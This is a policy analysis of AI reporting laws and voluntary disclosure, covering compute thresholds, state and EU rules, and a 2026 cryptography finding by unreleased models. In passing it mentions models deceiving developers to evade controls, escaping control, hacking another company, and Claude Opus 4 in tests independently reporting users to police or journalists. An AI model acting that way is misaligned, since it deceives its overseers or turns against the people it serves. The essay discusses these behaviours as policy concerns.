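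AI progress may have sped up a good deal in 2026. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives the right word a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it 60 per cent has a loss of 0.51. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

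This trend is imperfect evidence. It covers only 13 models, so the recent part can rest on only a few, and OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own software, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. Kaplan points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Still, an outsider could learn more about how far ahead the internal models were from these two voluntary publications than from anything a government had published under a reporting law.

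Models can also do harm without being released. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

### Who must report what

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best public model at the time, at about a fifth of that figure. Officials would therefore have heard about larger models while companies were still planning them, before the models could be tested.

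The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September, but the proposal never took effect. Egan and colleagues recount critics' objection that the executive order stretched a defence law to cover peacetime regulation of private companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No public document shows whether the information the department collected changed an official assessment.

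The table sets out the revoked order and three laws.

| Rule | Who must report | What the government receives | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | Companies training or planning a model above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures, test results | Continuing; quarterly under the proposed rule | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both |
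| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶; the fullest duties need revenue over $500 million | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Every three months by default; 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
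| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | Providers of models above 10²⁵, and others the Commission designates | Notice of the model, documents on request, serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice; incidents without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by helping somebody make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping the developer's control. The company writes both the assessment and the summary. It must send summaries every three months or on another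 "reasonable schedule" that it sets.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrower than the name suggests. It includes the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, but only if somebody dies or is injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. An internal model that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody might fall outside all of these cases.

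New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect on the same day as New York's. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state. An auditor could discover that a company's summary leaves out half of what its staff found, while an emergency office that sees only the summary could not. But an audit that checks whether a company followed its own procedures may provide little evidence of what its models can do.

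The American fines are small relative to a large AI company's revenue. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of that revenue would be nearly $2 billion, so only the European penalty is large enough to affect a decision on its own.

### Europe's powers and Europe's knowledge

The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that refuse to give it documents. It can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Companies that sign the code of practice, which adds detail to the Act, promise to give the Office a report on each high-risk model before selling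 it. They also promise to report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and model thefts within five. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter, according to Egan and colleagues.

The Office had more than 100 experts by late 2025 and about $54 million to begin its work. Only some of the experts assess frontier models, since the Office also promotes the use of AI in European industry. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lists limited awareness of frontier progress among Europe's critical gaps, although the Act had been law for more than a year. It also quotes a 2025 speech by Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who recalled that officials preparing the current EU budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected it "already next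 year". Approaching human reasoning is too vague a milestone to score either forecast against, but a revision of more than 20 years suggests that at least one of them had little basis.

Internal models are also a weak point in the European rules. The Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the market, and it exempts earlier research and testing. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. But a company that never meant to sell a model in Europe could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission. If Anthropic and OpenAI start keeping their best models for internal use, as some of their staff have proposed, the strongest of these laws may apply to a shrinking share of frontier models.

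The public has learned little about capabilities from any of these rules so far. California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, which describe how a company intends to test its models and how it would respond to a dangerous result. The incident reports and summaries of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised annual report on incidents until 2027. The laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. Officials in California may know more than the public does, but that information may not reach the federal officials who need it, because the law allows the office to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to.

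### The order of June 2026

The federal government has chosen voluntary sharing instead. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, signed after the alarm over Mythos, invites companies to submit models for classified tests and to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. In August, officials finished the framework that sets out the detailed terms, but they have not published it.

Thirty days of access would be long by current standards, since AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. But companies are asked to give at most 30 days, and the period ends at release, so it does not cover a model that stays internal. With Mythos, officials given the full 30 days would still have started 12 days after Anthropic's staff.

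The framework is secret, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, what result would lead officials to ask for a delay, or which agencies receive the findings. As a result, they cannot assess how it affects official judgments. A company deciding whether to cooperate presumably knows the terms, but an allied government, a bank or a member of Congress may not.

In September the administration added the White House Accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points include independent audits and internal controls to monitor what models can do. Its legal force has been described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,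 sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. An audit under the accord might resemble one under the Illinois law, but a company that dropped the accord's audits would face no fine.

### Models below the threshold

California, New York and the 2023 order all use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models their rules cover. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. It is also practical for lawmakers, because a company can calculate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on a test. But in December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, he added that the figure was far lower in many cases.

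The laws would miss different things depending on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. California's law uses both approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the summaries of internal use, the incident reports and the reports that accompany a release cover only the company's "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold.

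A company with $10 billion in revenue might have an older model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a newer one that took only 6 × 10²⁵ because its engineers had found better methods. The newer model is much better at hacking. The company would count as a large frontier developer because of the older model, but it would have to report only on that one. If the newer model deceived its developers in ordinary use, the law would not require them to report it to anyone.

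California's law may still cover some of these models because it counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If the newer model received another 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover it. As 机器之心 reports it, McCandlish's statement was about single training runs, so some Claude models may pass the threshold when all their training is added together. The law does not specify whether to count the operations another model used to write training data, which could also affect whether a model is covered.

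| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the duty covers | A strong model below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | A model above 10²⁶, or a very large computing cluster | The model, or the cluster | Missed, though officials might know of the cluster |
| California | One model above 10²⁶, plus revenue for the fullest duties | Models above 10²⁶ | Missed |
| New York | Much the same as California | Models above 10²⁶ | Missed |
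| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵, or designation | That model | Covered if above 10²⁵ or designated |

The cluster rule in the 2023 order was a sensible backup. It applied to data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, such a centre would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have known who owned the machines even if a company divided its computing among many smaller models.

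Illinois borrowed California's general approach, so its audits may have the same gap if they examine only how a company handles models above the threshold. The gap matters less for public models than for internal ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long accounts of their main releases, whatever the law requires. An unreleased model may have no such account, so officials would get only the confidential reports.

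Training compute is also becoming a less accurate proxy for capability as training methods improve. By an estimate drawn from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 5 × 10²³, three years later. The rate is an average over many tests and may not hold for a particular skill such as hacking. Even if the rate were only threefold, the same capability would take less than a twentieth of the original compute by October 2026. American analysts who used uranium ore to estimate the date of the first Soviet bomb had a similar problem, since they could measure the ore more easily than they could infer the date from it.

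Most earlier complaints about compute thresholds were that they would cover too many models, not too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the American one. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would spare officials from reading about ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that belong at the frontier. If regulators lowered it to include those models, officials would have to pick them out from hundreds of others.

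Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected this to catch only 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the work manageable. But if one company trained a giant model inefficiently, the threshold would rise and a more efficient competitor's model would no longer be covered.

A law could avoid the problem by requiring developers above a certain size to report on their most capable models, however they trained them. California already uses a suitable test of size, $500 million in revenue. Someone would still have to decide which models are the most capable, but a company can judge its own models far more easily than a regulator can infer their capability from a count of training operations. A company with little revenue and one exceptional model would be exempt, as it would be today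 if it trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Pachocki has proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, because a better method lowers loss even when compute stays the same. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A regulator would also need to agree on the text used to measure loss, because a company that chose its own could pick text on which its model looked weaker.

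### Should reporting be compulsory?

Egan and colleagues argue that voluntary sharing has worked so far but will weaken as it demands more of companies. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to make while no model is dangerous, but once models come close, keeping it can require expensive safeguards or a delayed release while a competitor launches its own product.

Google agreed in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next year, it published a short description three weeks late and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. Sixty British parliamentarians complained. Outsiders could see the delay because the commitment was public, but they might not notice if a company began telling a government less than it used to.

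Honesty can also put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when encouraged to take the initiative in tests, often tried to report serious misconduct by its users to the police or to journalists. This drew criticism of the company, although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. A rule requiring every developer to run and report such tests would have removed much of the disadvantage of disclosing first. That seems a better reason for mandatory reporting than the fear that companies will lie.

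Even so, Egan and colleagues want the government only to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. The Defense Production Act might again supply the authority, since officials used it for 17 industrial assessments between 2018 and 2024. But most of the Act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when they wrote. Egan and colleagues also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, which would give officials a way to learn that a company had stopped sharing.

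Opponents of reporting laws expect them to produce paperwork. California's law partly supports this view, because a company can comply by summarising an assessment it designed itself. An agency with few specialists would struggle to tell a thorough summary from an empty one. Voluntary access for skilled evaluators can reveal much more. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research.

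The same case also shows the limits of voluntary access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the company had made cuts. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that might help other developers, a plausible reason because a description of a better training method is very valuable to a competitor. A government could have read the evidence confidentially, but METR had access only because Anthropic agreed.

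Anthropic plans to go further and give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These are useful measures of internal progress, but no American law requires Anthropic to publish them, and it can stop at any time.

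The risk of leaks is a serious objection to compulsory reporting. A government file on every company's internal models would be a target for foreign spies, and reporting to several states would create several such files. Companies could reduce the risk by showing officials the details on company premises and filing only the conclusions. That would be slower, and the officials would need enough expertise to know what to ask for.

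Compulsion may also make people less candid. An engineer who knows that a frank memo will go to a regulator, and perhaps later to a court, may write a milder one or call a colleague. The developer whose lawyers advised against helping the government with weapons tests was already worried about liability under a voluntary system, and a legal duty might make this fear more common. Egan and colleagues suggest protection from liability as one remedy.

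American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Governments could similarly require AI companies to report a few facts, such as the existence of a new internal model and its main test scores, and protect anything else the companies chose to disclose. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies' disclosures may involve trade secrets, which pilots' reports of near misses seldom do.

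### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. According to their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

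The government acted on the reports before the public knew about them. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, citing private disclosures from AI companies. It also briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). OpenAI and Anthropic will move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

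This is the best evidence so far for voluntary sharing. Officials learned what unreleased models could do, in enough detail to change their advice and early enough to warn others. The reporting laws would probably not have produced the same result. The discovery was not an incident under California's law or the European one, because nobody had been harmed. The company might have mentioned it months later in a summary of internal risks sent to California's state government, but only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the company considered the finding a catastrophic risk.

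But companies had unusually strong reasons to share this finding. The weaknesses threatened their own systems and everyone else's, keeping quiet would have been hard to defend if a foreign laboratory had found the same thing, and the discovery was impressive. A company would have less to gain from reporting that its best model had escaped its controls, or that a test for biological weapons had gone badly just before a launch. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would report a finding that hurt only themselves.

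Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' cooperation to the September accord. The accord may have helped, but Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated with government testers since 2024 and have not said whether they made these discoveries before or after signing it.

The public part of the process went badly. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a different result, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA told people to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, eight technology companies backed the call, and a separate official statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply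 in price. Officials had an accurate assessment but kept it private, so the public had to guess how serious the problem was, and many people overestimated it.

Outsiders also cannot check how quickly the companies told the government. The joint statement calls the reports prompt, but the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. There are good reasons to hide the methods, and publishing the dates could help an adversary work out which model made the discovery. But officials could record the dates privately and later publish the average delay between discovery and report.
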